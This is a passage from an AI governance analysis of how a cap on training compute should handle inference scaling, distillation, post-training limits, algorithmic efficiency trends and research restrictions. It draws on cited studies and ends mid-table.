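How much training compute extra inference can replace depends on the technique. In the examples from Davidson and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning uses 10 times as much inference compute and improves performance as much as at least a 9-fold increase in training compute would. Choosing the best of 100 answers uses 200 times as much inference compute and is equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

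Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares inference with reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two such increases, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning:

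increase in reinforcement learning compute ≈ (increase in inference compute)²

If this held in general, a developer could make up for a 100-fold cut in reinforcement learning compute by using 10 times as much inference compute. A cap would then do little to limit the abilities that come from reinforcement learning, at least for users willing to pay for the extra inference.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt the formula. OpenAI's charts contain few points and omit the numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change the relation. In one study, at much lower levels of compute, an improved form of reinforcement learning raised scores more than twice as fast as a common older one. If methods at the frontier improved as much, the two kinds of compute would be worth about the same, and the square would disappear from the formula.

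Inference also cannot replace training on tasks that the model never gets right. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference.

### Whether to count inference

The argument for counting inference is that a government wants to limit what people can do with AI, and anyone who pays for more inference can do more. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, warns that rapid growth in the compute used by deployed models could undermine rules based on training compute. A user who needs only one success, such as one working design for a weapon, may be willing to pay 100 times the normal price.

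The compute needed to run each copy limits dangers that require many copies of a model. Chips that can normally run 1,000 copies can run only 10 if each copy uses 100 times as much compute. Ord expects that heavy use of inference would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

But that protection weakens quickly. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, through cheaper chips, more concise reasoning and smaller models. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times too much to be practical would become affordable in two to three years. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of research-level mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

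Counting inference toward a model's FLOP total would be difficult and would achieve little. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, but they can't know how much people will use the finished model. If governments added up all its use, a popular and harmless model would eventually exceed any cap. If they counted each task separately, almost no task would come near the cap. For example, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to generate a million tokens, which is one five-millionth of a 10^24 FLOP cap.

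Governments could instead control how chips in data centres are used. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to distinguish inference on existing models from training, but their draft agreement focuses on preventing training. They say controls on inference would be more invasive, and that governments would need them if someone had already trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe.

The practical approach for a training cap is to leave inference out of the FLOP count and allow for it in the margin. If governments test models with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford, the capability they measure already includes most of the gain from inference. If they test only at ordinary settings, they need extra margin, perhaps 10-fold or more on the evidence above. Growth in what users can afford would also shrink the margin each year, so governments would have to repeat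 the tests with larger budgets.

Unlike other inference, inference during reinforcement learning permanently improves the model, because the model is trained on the attempts it generates. The developer also controls this compute and can record it, so counting it is reasonable.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Learning from the teacher's answers or explanations can take far less compute than working them out from ordinary text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took 3% of the compute to train, an apparent 33-fold gain. Counting the teacher's training compute too would bring the total to 103% of the original and eliminate the gain.

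For distillation, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the student model, partly because one teacher can serve any number of students and already exists when the students' developers begin. But a cap's effect depends on what developers can still do once the agreement is in force. Old models would remain in use, so a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could learn from a teacher trained with 10^26.

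Distilling existing models would reduce the compute needed to match them but would not by itself produce better ones. If the best teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, distillation could give students trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP the equivalent of at most about 100 times more compute. A policy meant only to stop new models from surpassing the best existing one could still work despite that gain. If a government wanted new models to stay well below the old frontier, however, distillation could close the whole gap.

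An effective cap would also stop the supply of stronger teacher models. In the past, developers released better models every few months and others distilled them, which contributed to catch-up year after year. Under a cap, distillation methods might still improve, but the remaining gain would shrink as student models approached the existing teachers.

Student models may never get that close. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't have strong general abilities however they are trained, and that heavily distilled models are more brittle than one would expect from their benchmark scores. Distillation also explains only part of the rapid catch-up, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress.

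Governments could count the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs, even if they ignored the teacher's own training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the teacher, and training on it takes about six per parameter of the student. If the teacher is ten times larger and the student sees each token once, the cost for every student parameter is

2 × 10 + 6 = 26 operations per token

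Of the 26 units of compute, 6 are used to train the student and 20 to generate the teacher's outputs. A cap that counted both would allow less than a quarter as much training on those outputs as a cap that counted only the student's training. Developers could avoid this reduction by reusing the outputs or by collecting them before the agreement starts.

Counting the teacher's full training compute would be much stricter, because any student of a 10^26 FLOP model would exceed a 10^24 FLOP cap before its own training began. This would in effect ban training on the output of models above the cap. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because AI-written text is now common on the web and a developer may train on it without knowing.

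### Counting rules in drafts and laws

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Prompting changes no parameters, so it is not a training run, and they also exclude it from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers could not lower their FLOP total by using less precise arithmetic.

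Post-training has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main cap. This limit is intended mainly for models that already exist, and the draft treats any further training of those models as post-training. That would include the work described in *A technical report on Composer 2*, in which Cursor continued to pre-train an open Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, before applying reinforcement learning. The limit would also forbid a developer from repeating DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning on an existing model, since that took six times the limit. Microsoft's reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning took less than a thousandth of the limit, and less than a hundredth of the 10^22 FLOP above which developers must report a run.

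Whether the limit of 10^23 FLOP prevents a given improvement depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. Davidson and colleagues found that post-training improvements typically needed less than 1% of that compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 0.1% of the original training compute, about the share that Toolformer needed and less than InstructGPT needed. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it is 1%, enough for either. The measured shares come from much smaller models, so they are only a rough guide.

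The draft's definitions and its article on training also do not specify whether the compute of several post-training runs on one model is added together, so a developer might stay within the limit by dividing a large run into smaller ones. They do not add the compute of a teacher model, or of generating data in advance, to the student model's total either. Inspectors could still object to runs above 10^22 FLOP, for which developers would have to show them all the code and data and use only approved methods, but nobody would check runs below that level.

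The limit for old models would have to fall at its own rate. If post-training became 3-fold more efficient each year, a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow ever larger improvements to models that may already be close to dangerous. Lowering the limit 3-fold a year would bring it to 10^22 FLOP after 2.1 years. From then on, governments would also have to lower the reporting threshold, or developers could break the limit without having to report it.

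The European Union's AI Act counts more of the compute behind synthetic data. It includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in a model's total, as long as they are intended to improve the model before deployment. The wording covers the compute used to run a teacher model to produce training data, but does not explicitly include the compute used to train the teacher.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, or 330 times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. The test decides who has legal duties, so it doesn't need to cover small changes that a cap would have to prevent. It would be far too loose as a limit on capability, because most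 of the techniques in the first table use less than 1% of the original training compute.

### One-off and continuing gains

A gain that happens once raises the capability of the largest legal run and then stops. Governments can prepare for it with enough margin, or respond with a single cut. A continuing gain uses up any margin eventually, so they have to lower the cap faster. If J is the size of a one-off gain, the decline rule becomes

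effective compute allowed = C0 × J × (a/g)^t

and the margin lasts

years until the margin is used up = ln(M/J) / ln(a/g)

Here *a* contains only the continuing gains. If better pre-training and better post-training each reduce the compute needed 3-fold a year, and the gains are independent, *a* is 3 × 3 = 9. The table shows what would happen to a cap that governments lower 3-fold a year, starting with a margin of 100:

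| Continuing gains (a) | One-off gain (J) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, pre-training only | None | Margin stays at 100 |
| 3× a year, pre-training only | 10× | Margin falls to 10 and stays there |
| 9× a year, with post-training | None | Margin lasts 4.2 years |
| 9× a year, with post-training | 10× | Margin lasts 2.1 years |

If the cap is scheduled to fall 3-fold a year, a single 10-fold gain cancels out 2.1 years of cuts. To restore the original margin, governments would have to cut the cap 10-fold at once, in addition to the planned cuts. Until they noticed the gain and agreed on the cut, only the margin would protect them. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar safety buffer for individual models. Protective measures would start before a model reaches a dangerous level, because later techniques may make it more capable.

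The switch to reasoning models and the shift of compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning were probably one-off gains. The shift has to stop once reinforcement learning takes most of the budget. Improvements in reinforcement learning methods and training tasks may continue for years. The distinction between one-off and continuing gains depends partly on how long the agreement lasts, because one-off gains can recur. The transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 each gave a gain of about 10-fold. One such gain every seven years averages 1.4-fold a year, but if a gain arrived in the first year, a cap lowered at that average rate would still be about 7-fold too high just afterwards.

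Governments also have to avoid counting the same gain twice. The 3-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, so governments would need to add post-training gains to it. Epoch AI notes that several later estimates, including Scher's median of 16-fold, already include some post-training gains, so multiplying 16 by another 3 would exaggerate the rate.

Those later estimates may also treat a one-off gain as a continuing one. If reasoning models brought a single 10-fold gain during the two and a half years the data cover, they multiplied the measured yearly rate by about 2.5. A measured rate of 16-fold a year would then mean a continuing rate of about 6.4-fold. A government that accepted this correction could lower its cap more slowly, but it would need to leave enough margin for the next gain of the same size.

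## Whether a cap would itself slow algorithmic progress

The measured efficiency rates come from years when AI developers were rapidly adding chips, researchers and money. A cap could change those conditions. If efficiency then improved more slowly, governments could lower the cap more slowly too.

### Growth behind the historical rates

The training compute of the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of growth in other inputs. Leading developers increased their staff 2- to 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

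To see how much of the progress depended on this growth, Cunningham and colleagues compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort, which combines researchers and compute:

return to research (r) = ln a / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

If both grow 3-fold a year, r is 1. In their model, ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if effort keeps growing too. Suppose effort had been tripling every year and then stopped growing. If doubling the effort doubles the pace of discovery, the model implies

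efficiency after t years = (1 + t × ln 3)^r

If r is 1, efficiency would improve 6.5-fold in five years, rather than the 243-fold expected if effort had kept tripling. If efficiency historically improved 10-fold a year, r is 2.1, and the five-year gain falls from 100,000-fold to about 50-fold. This calculation leaves out any help from AI systems. It also assumes that developers stop adding staff and chips, though a cap on training runs would not require them to.

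### How a cap could affect research

A cap would end the largest training runs, where developers find out whether an idea works at scale, and it might also reduce the compute available for experiments. But it would give researchers a reason to work on methods that save compute.

Large runs matter because small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods work only in large models, and developers would find fewer of them without large runs. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Under a cap, however, developers would need to know only what works at the legal size, and they could still test that. Losing the largest runs would therefore slow progress at the old frontier more than progress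 just below the cap, and the cap has to fall to offset the latter.

Most research compute goes to experiments, and a cap on individual training runs would leave nearly all of them legal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could complete about 850 runs of 10^22 FLOP every day, each using 1% of the compute allowed under a 10^24 FLOP cap. A cap could still reduce experiments indirectly. Leading developers depend more on outside investment than on revenue, and investors might pay for fewer chips and researchers if no new model could surpass existing ones.

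In an online discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 post, commenters disagree about how researchers would respond to tighter compute limits. One argues that most past innovations would never have happened if computers had stopped improving, because researchers would have skipped the necessary trial and error or published results from tests too small to attract notice. This commenter expects scarce compute to push people towards minor adjustments of no lasting value. Another replies that researchers mostly need many small runs, which typical proposals to restrict AI chips would not block.

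Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite possibility. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building large models. Under a lasting cap, they might instead find methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do. The rate of algorithmic progress measured at the frontier could then fall while the rate at the cap held steady or rose.

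### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

If governments restricted experiments, researchers might compensate by designing them more carefully or learning more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how far this is possible. They use 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data combine headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute.

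When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, companies use more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how strongly they respond:

ln(research compute / researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so more research labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds research back. This equation gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that research labour can replace compute fairly easily.

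Whitfill and Wu also try an equation that counts experiments instead of FLOP. Because experiments at close to full size take more compute as leading models grow, they divide research compute by training compute to get the number of such experiments a company can run. They estimate σ at −0.10 with this version. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

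The results disagree because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the period, companies shifted their research spending from wages towards compute. When compute is measured in FLOP, this looks like companies substituting compute for labour as compute got cheaper. But the price of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages, and companies still shifted spending towards them, which suggests they could not do without them.

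The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research compute was nine times training compute. The level of the ratio does not affect σ, but any change in it over time could badly distort the result for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

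A cap would not necessarily slow research, even if experiments are essential. The number of full-size experiments a developer can run is its research compute divided by the compute needed for a full training run. If a cap makes the largest legal run ten times smaller, the same chips can run ten times as many full-size experiments. On this view, research below the cap would slow only if governments also cut the compute available for experiments.

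### How much compute past innovations needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A quarter of the innovations took almost none, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training a model.

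Barnett then asks how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on their total compute, which is stricter than a limit on single runs. Limiting each research group to the training compute of GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion may be too strong. The figures leave out failed experiments, most of the later work to confirm that an idea works at scale, post-training, and methods that companies keep secret. They also give a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in this group will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Researchers could spread this over many runs under the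 cap, but the compute allowed for each run would shrink while the total they needed grew.

The most valuable innovations may also be the ones that need scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort several innovations by whether their benefits depend on large amounts of compute, and estimate the savings from published results:

| Innovation | Saving in training compute | Needs large compute to pay off |
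|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11× | Yes |
| Sparse attention (comparing each token with only some of the others) | 4.8–7× | Yes |
| Rotary embeddings (a newer way to encode word order) | 1.7× | No |
| Layer normalisation (a way to stabilise training) | 1.67× | No |

These figures suggest that progress under a tight cap would continue in smaller steps. But researchers may be able to invent an innovation with little compute even if it only helps in large training runs. A 10^24 FLOP cap is 25,000 times the compute used in the transformer's experiments, and runs at that cap are large enough to benefit from the transformer.

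Sanderson and colleagues also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three innovations that they classify as independent of scale together reduced the compute needed 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. If such innovations generally save a larger share of compute in smaller models, a falling cap would make them more valuable. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from two small models, both trained for less than a tenth of the usual number of steps.

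### Chinese developers under export controls

The closest thing to a test is the United States' restriction of exports of advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt progress.

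The comparison does not isolate the effect of scarce chips. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design and lower-precision arithmetic, while Meta may have used compute unusually inefficiently. Some observers also doubt DeepSeek's figures. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have achieved with more chips. Its chief executive has said that money was never the problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

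DeepSeek could also draw on research from developers who faced no such limits. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek, and he thinks that overstates its share because companies tend to cite their own work. Epoch AI says distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. Under an international cap, every developer would face the limit, and no one could legally supply new methods or teacher models developed with more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek's progress under export controls shows that a company with fewer chips can keep up with the world's research, but it provides little evidence on how fast that research would advance if everyone were constrained.

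### AI systems as researchers

Existing AI systems could do some of the algorithmic research even if a cap reduced the number of people working on it. These systems would remain in use after an agreement began, and anyone with enough chips could run many copies.

AI developers report large effects from AI on their own work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude models made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reports that its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its April 2026 comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

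None of these figures measures how quickly developers find better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold estimate is very likely too high, and a broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Writing more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. A share that grows 100-fold may also have started close to zero.

Direct tests give mixed results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress once an attempt had cost a few thousand dollars, while human researchers continued to find improvements at a steadier cost. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments and finds that the progress they get from each unit of experiment compute doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's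 Capabilities Index. Better AI systems might therefore offset a shortage of experiment compute. But each TasteVal task ran on a single H100 and gave quick, clear results, unlike much research on large models.

More capable AI could also speed up the research that produces still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute:

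r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The index rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. For r to equal 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's 4-fold figure, spread over a rise of 16 points, gives only 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening.

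That conclusion depends on the efficiency rate. The calculation uses growth of 3-fold a year for both efficiency and research effort. If efficiency has improved 10-fold a year with the same growth in effort, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, slightly below the 9% estimate. The margin of safety in the original calculation is therefore small. This does not show that progress is accelerating by itself, because the 9% estimate is probably too high.

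An effective cap would interrupt this feedback, because new models would stop becoming more capable. Existing models could still speed up research, and developers could speed it up further by running more copies. If the cap fell too slowly, new models would eventually surpass the old ones and the feedback could resume, accelerating efficiency gains that the cap was already failing to offset.

### Restricting research as well as compute

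The Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not expect a cap to be enough by itself. Scher argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that better algorithms and data will keep raising capabilities if governments control only compute. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect.

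Enforcing such a ban would be difficult. About half the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Confirming that an idea works at scale takes more compute, so it is easier to detect. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could interview them, review their code and encourage whistleblowers. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching human experts would no longer be enough, and a secret data centre could both develop ideas and test them.

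Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for a research ban for political repression or surveillance, and that badly designed rules could suppress legitimate research. Inspectors would also sometimes block harmless work, because it is hard to predict which research will advance capabilities. And if progress depends heavily on growing compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a ban is less necessary, because a compute cap alone would slow progress more.

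Even a complete halt to new research would not immediately stop efficiency from improving. Leading companies already have methods that others lack, and Scher notes that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Other developers would keep catching up as these secrets spread. A research ban would also make it harder to measure how fast efficiency was improving, because researchers would publish fewer methods and anyone improving them illegally would hide the results.

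### What a halved rate would mean for the schedule

Suppose efficiency would improve 10-fold a year without an agreement, and a cap halves the logarithm of that rate. The new rate is

10^(1/2) ≈ 3.2-fold a year

The table shows the effect on the schedule, along with a larger slowdown in which only a quarter of the logarithmic rate remains:

| Share of logarithmic rate remaining | Efficiency rate | Halving time | Life of a flat cap, M = 100 | 10^24 FLOP cap after five years, g = a |
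|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10× a year | 3.6 months | 2 years | 10^19 FLOP |
| 50% | 3.2× a year | 7.2 months | 4 years | 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 25% | 1.8× a year | 14 months | 8 years | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |

Halving the rate of algorithmic progress would let governments set the cap about 300 times higher after five years, but might require deep cuts to research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the pace of progress varies with the square root of research compute, so developers must quadruple their compute to double the pace. On that assumption, governments would have to remove three quarters of research compute to halve it. A limit on single runs that left most experiments legal would remove far less.

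A ban on research could slow progress more. If the logarithmic rate of progress also scales with the square root of total research effort, a fall in effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, which is Scher's estimate, would leave 10% to 32% of that rate. A 10-fold yearly improvement would become 1.3-fold to 2.1-fold. Both the square-root relationship and Scher's estimate are assumptions, so a government could not safely base a schedule on them.

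Relying on a slowdown before anyone has observed one would be risky. If governments cut the cap only 3.2-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving 10-fold a year, a 100-fold margin would disappear in four years. Any slowdown may also come late, because developers would still be testing ideas they already have. If it took two years to arrive, efficiency would improve 100-fold while the cap fell only 10-fold, shrinking the margin from 100-fold to 10-fold.

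The alternative is to cut the cap 10-fold a year until measurements show that progress has slowed. If the rate of progress had halved on the first day, the cap would be ten times lower than necessary after two years. Governments could then raise the cap, or leave it unchanged for two more years while algorithmic efficiency caught up. They would have blocked some harmless models, but they could permit those later. If they had instead counted on a slowdown that never came, the cap would have been too high, and they could not reliably recall the models that developers had already trained and copied.

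## Efficiency rates outside language models

A cap on training compute would apply to every kind of AI model, including those that recognise images, play games or predict the structure of proteins. Nearly all the efficiency rates so far come from language models. If other fields improve at different speeds, a cap that falls at the right rate for one field will be too strict or too loose for the rest.

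### Image recognition

Image recognition has a long record because researchers have tested models on the same collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet, for over a decade. In 2012, a model called AlexNet scored higher than any earlier system. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained 15 openly available models to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the collection needed to reach that accuracy.

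By 2019 the most efficient model, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or improved 1.7-fold a year. The result depends a little on how long AlexNet trained, since its accuracy hardly rose towards the end. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, EfficientNet would have needed 30 times less compute, an improvement of 1.6-fold a year.

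Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead used the published results of roughly a hundred models. They fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, data and release date, much as Ho and colleagues later did for language. The rate again comes from dividing one estimated effect by another:

halving time in years = ln 2 × compute effect / date effect

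The central estimates, 0.154 for compute and 0.159 for date, give an efficiency doubling time of about 8 months. Refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data gave an average of 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI restates this as 0.4 powers of ten a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775 (1.8-fold to 6-fold).

Erdil and Besiroglu object that the 2020 result depends on the score chosen. An old design can reach an easy score with moderately more compute, so newer designs appear to save little. It may never reach a hard score however much compute it gets, so the saving looks enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this by estimating the rate at several levels of accuracy:

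| Images labelled correctly | Halving time | Efficiency rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× a year |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× a year |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× a year |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× a year |
| 88% | 0.7 months | About 250,000× a year |

The last row is too extreme to take literally, and it accounts for most of the roughly tenfold variation in halving times. As the threshold rises from 60% to 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. Hernandez and Brown also found little change when they repeated their calculation for a stronger model, ResNet-50, and got a doubling time of 17 months. The threshold matters most near the best score any model has reached.

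The choice of accuracy level can't explain why the two studies disagree. AlexNet labelled about 63% of images correctly, and at that level Erdil and Besiroglu still find a halving time of under 8 months, half that of Hernandez and Brown. Retraining may be part of the reason, because it gives old designs the benefit of newer practice. Hernandez and Brown believe their retrained AlexNet had better starting values than the original, which would make later progress look smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu say their method also picks up improvements in the software that runs on the chips. A cap set in FLOP doesn't have to offset faster software, so the relevant rate may lie between 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year.

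Both estimates are old, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still uses the nine-month figure. Applying that figure to other fields is risky. In a 2023 forecast, Epoch AI used image recognition as a baseline for progress towards much more capable general AI, and multiplied the exponential growth rate by a factor from a staff poll. The central guess was about two thirds, which would reduce growth from 2.5-fold a year to 1.8-fold. Ho and colleagues later estimated that efficiency grew 3-fold a year for language models, faster than for image recognition.

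### Games and simulated movement

Studies of reinforcement learning often measure efficiency by how much experience a program needs rather than how much compute. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compares how many frames of play different programs needed to reach a fixed score. On a set of 57 Atari video games, the number of frames halved every 10 to 18 months, an efficiency gain of 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year. For simulated bodies learning to move, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images.

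These figures don't show how fast a cap should fall, because developers can reduce the experience a program needs by using more compute. Dorner describes a program that needed less than a tenth as many frames after researchers retuned it to learn from each frame more often, and cites a 32-fold increase in compute per frame. With a tenth as many frames, that increase would roughly triple total compute. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) finds that the trade-off between data and compute can be predicted from the number of updates a program makes for each new piece of data. More updates reduce the data needed but use more compute. Dorner thinks most improvements added much less compute than the 32-fold case, so some of the progress probably did save compute, but Dorner's study doesn't measure how much.

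For games such as Go, only isolated comparisons exist. Hernandez and Brown calculate that AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero to play Go equally well, about a year later. OpenAI needed 5 times less compute to retrain its program for the video game Dota 2 after two months. Each saving came mainly from one group improving its own system, so Hernandez and Brown treat these savings separately from trends across a research community.

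Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports a larger saving. His program KataGo needed about 50 times less computation than comparable methods. It overtook the final version of ELF, a rival program, after 19 days on fewer than 30 chips, while ELF had used thousands of chips for two weeks. Wu thinks much of the gain could transfer to other problems, but *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that a method that helps a program complete more long games of Go may not be the best use of compute in chess. None of these comparisons gives a yearly rate for games.

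### Image generation and biology

No good yearly estimate appears to exist for models that generate images or video, although training them certainly takes less compute than it once did. According to *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), early diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, took hundreds of thousands of chip-hours to train. Developers later reduced this drastically by having models work on compressed images. To turn such savings into an efficiency rate, researchers would have to compare the FLOP used to train models of equal quality.

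There is also no good estimate of the efficiency rate for biological sequence models, which learn from the order of the building blocks in proteins or DNA. The published trends track how much compute developers used, so they don't show how much was saved through better efficiency. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that training compute grew 8-fold to 10-fold a year over six years. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, later found that the rapid growth lasted from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed.

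Better methods save compute in protein modelling. In *ProtModernBERT*, Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an older type of protein model with modern components, which reduced the compute needed to train it. At low levels of compute, the components mattered more than the number of parameters. However, the paper compares designs and doesn't measure a trend over time.

Compute may be a poor guide to progress in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and concludes that the quantity and quality of data seem to limit the field more than compute does. If so, a new set of laboratory measurements could suddenly make small models more capable. That would count as an efficiency gain for the purposes of a cap, but past trends in algorithms would not predict it.

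### Uneven progress in older algorithms

Rates of improvement vary even more across computer science as a whole. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family solves one exactly defined problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% (11-fold) a year. The median family improved 6% a year on problems with a thousand items, 15% with a million and 28% with a billion.

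Progress also came in jumps. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, often decades apart. How large a jump was could depend heavily on the size of the problem. Better algorithms for finding the most similar item in a collection to a given one reduced computation 15-fold with 100 items and about 4-million-fold with 100 million. Rates for exact problems don't carry over to AI, where models give approximate answers, but they make a single rate for all of AI seem unlikely.

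The measured rate can vary even within one field. Hernandez and Brown cite a test in which software for solving certain planning problems doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, though the head of a company that sells such software designed the test. A later study cited by Erdil and Besiroglu found only about a 50-fold gain from 2001 to 2020, or a doubling roughly every three and a half years.

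### Two fields under one cap

Suppose efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year in one field and 10-fold in another, and both start under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The table shows what three possible schedules would do after three years:

| Yearly cut | Cap after three years | Effective compute allowed, slower field | Effective compute allowed, faster field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP | Unchanged | 64× more |
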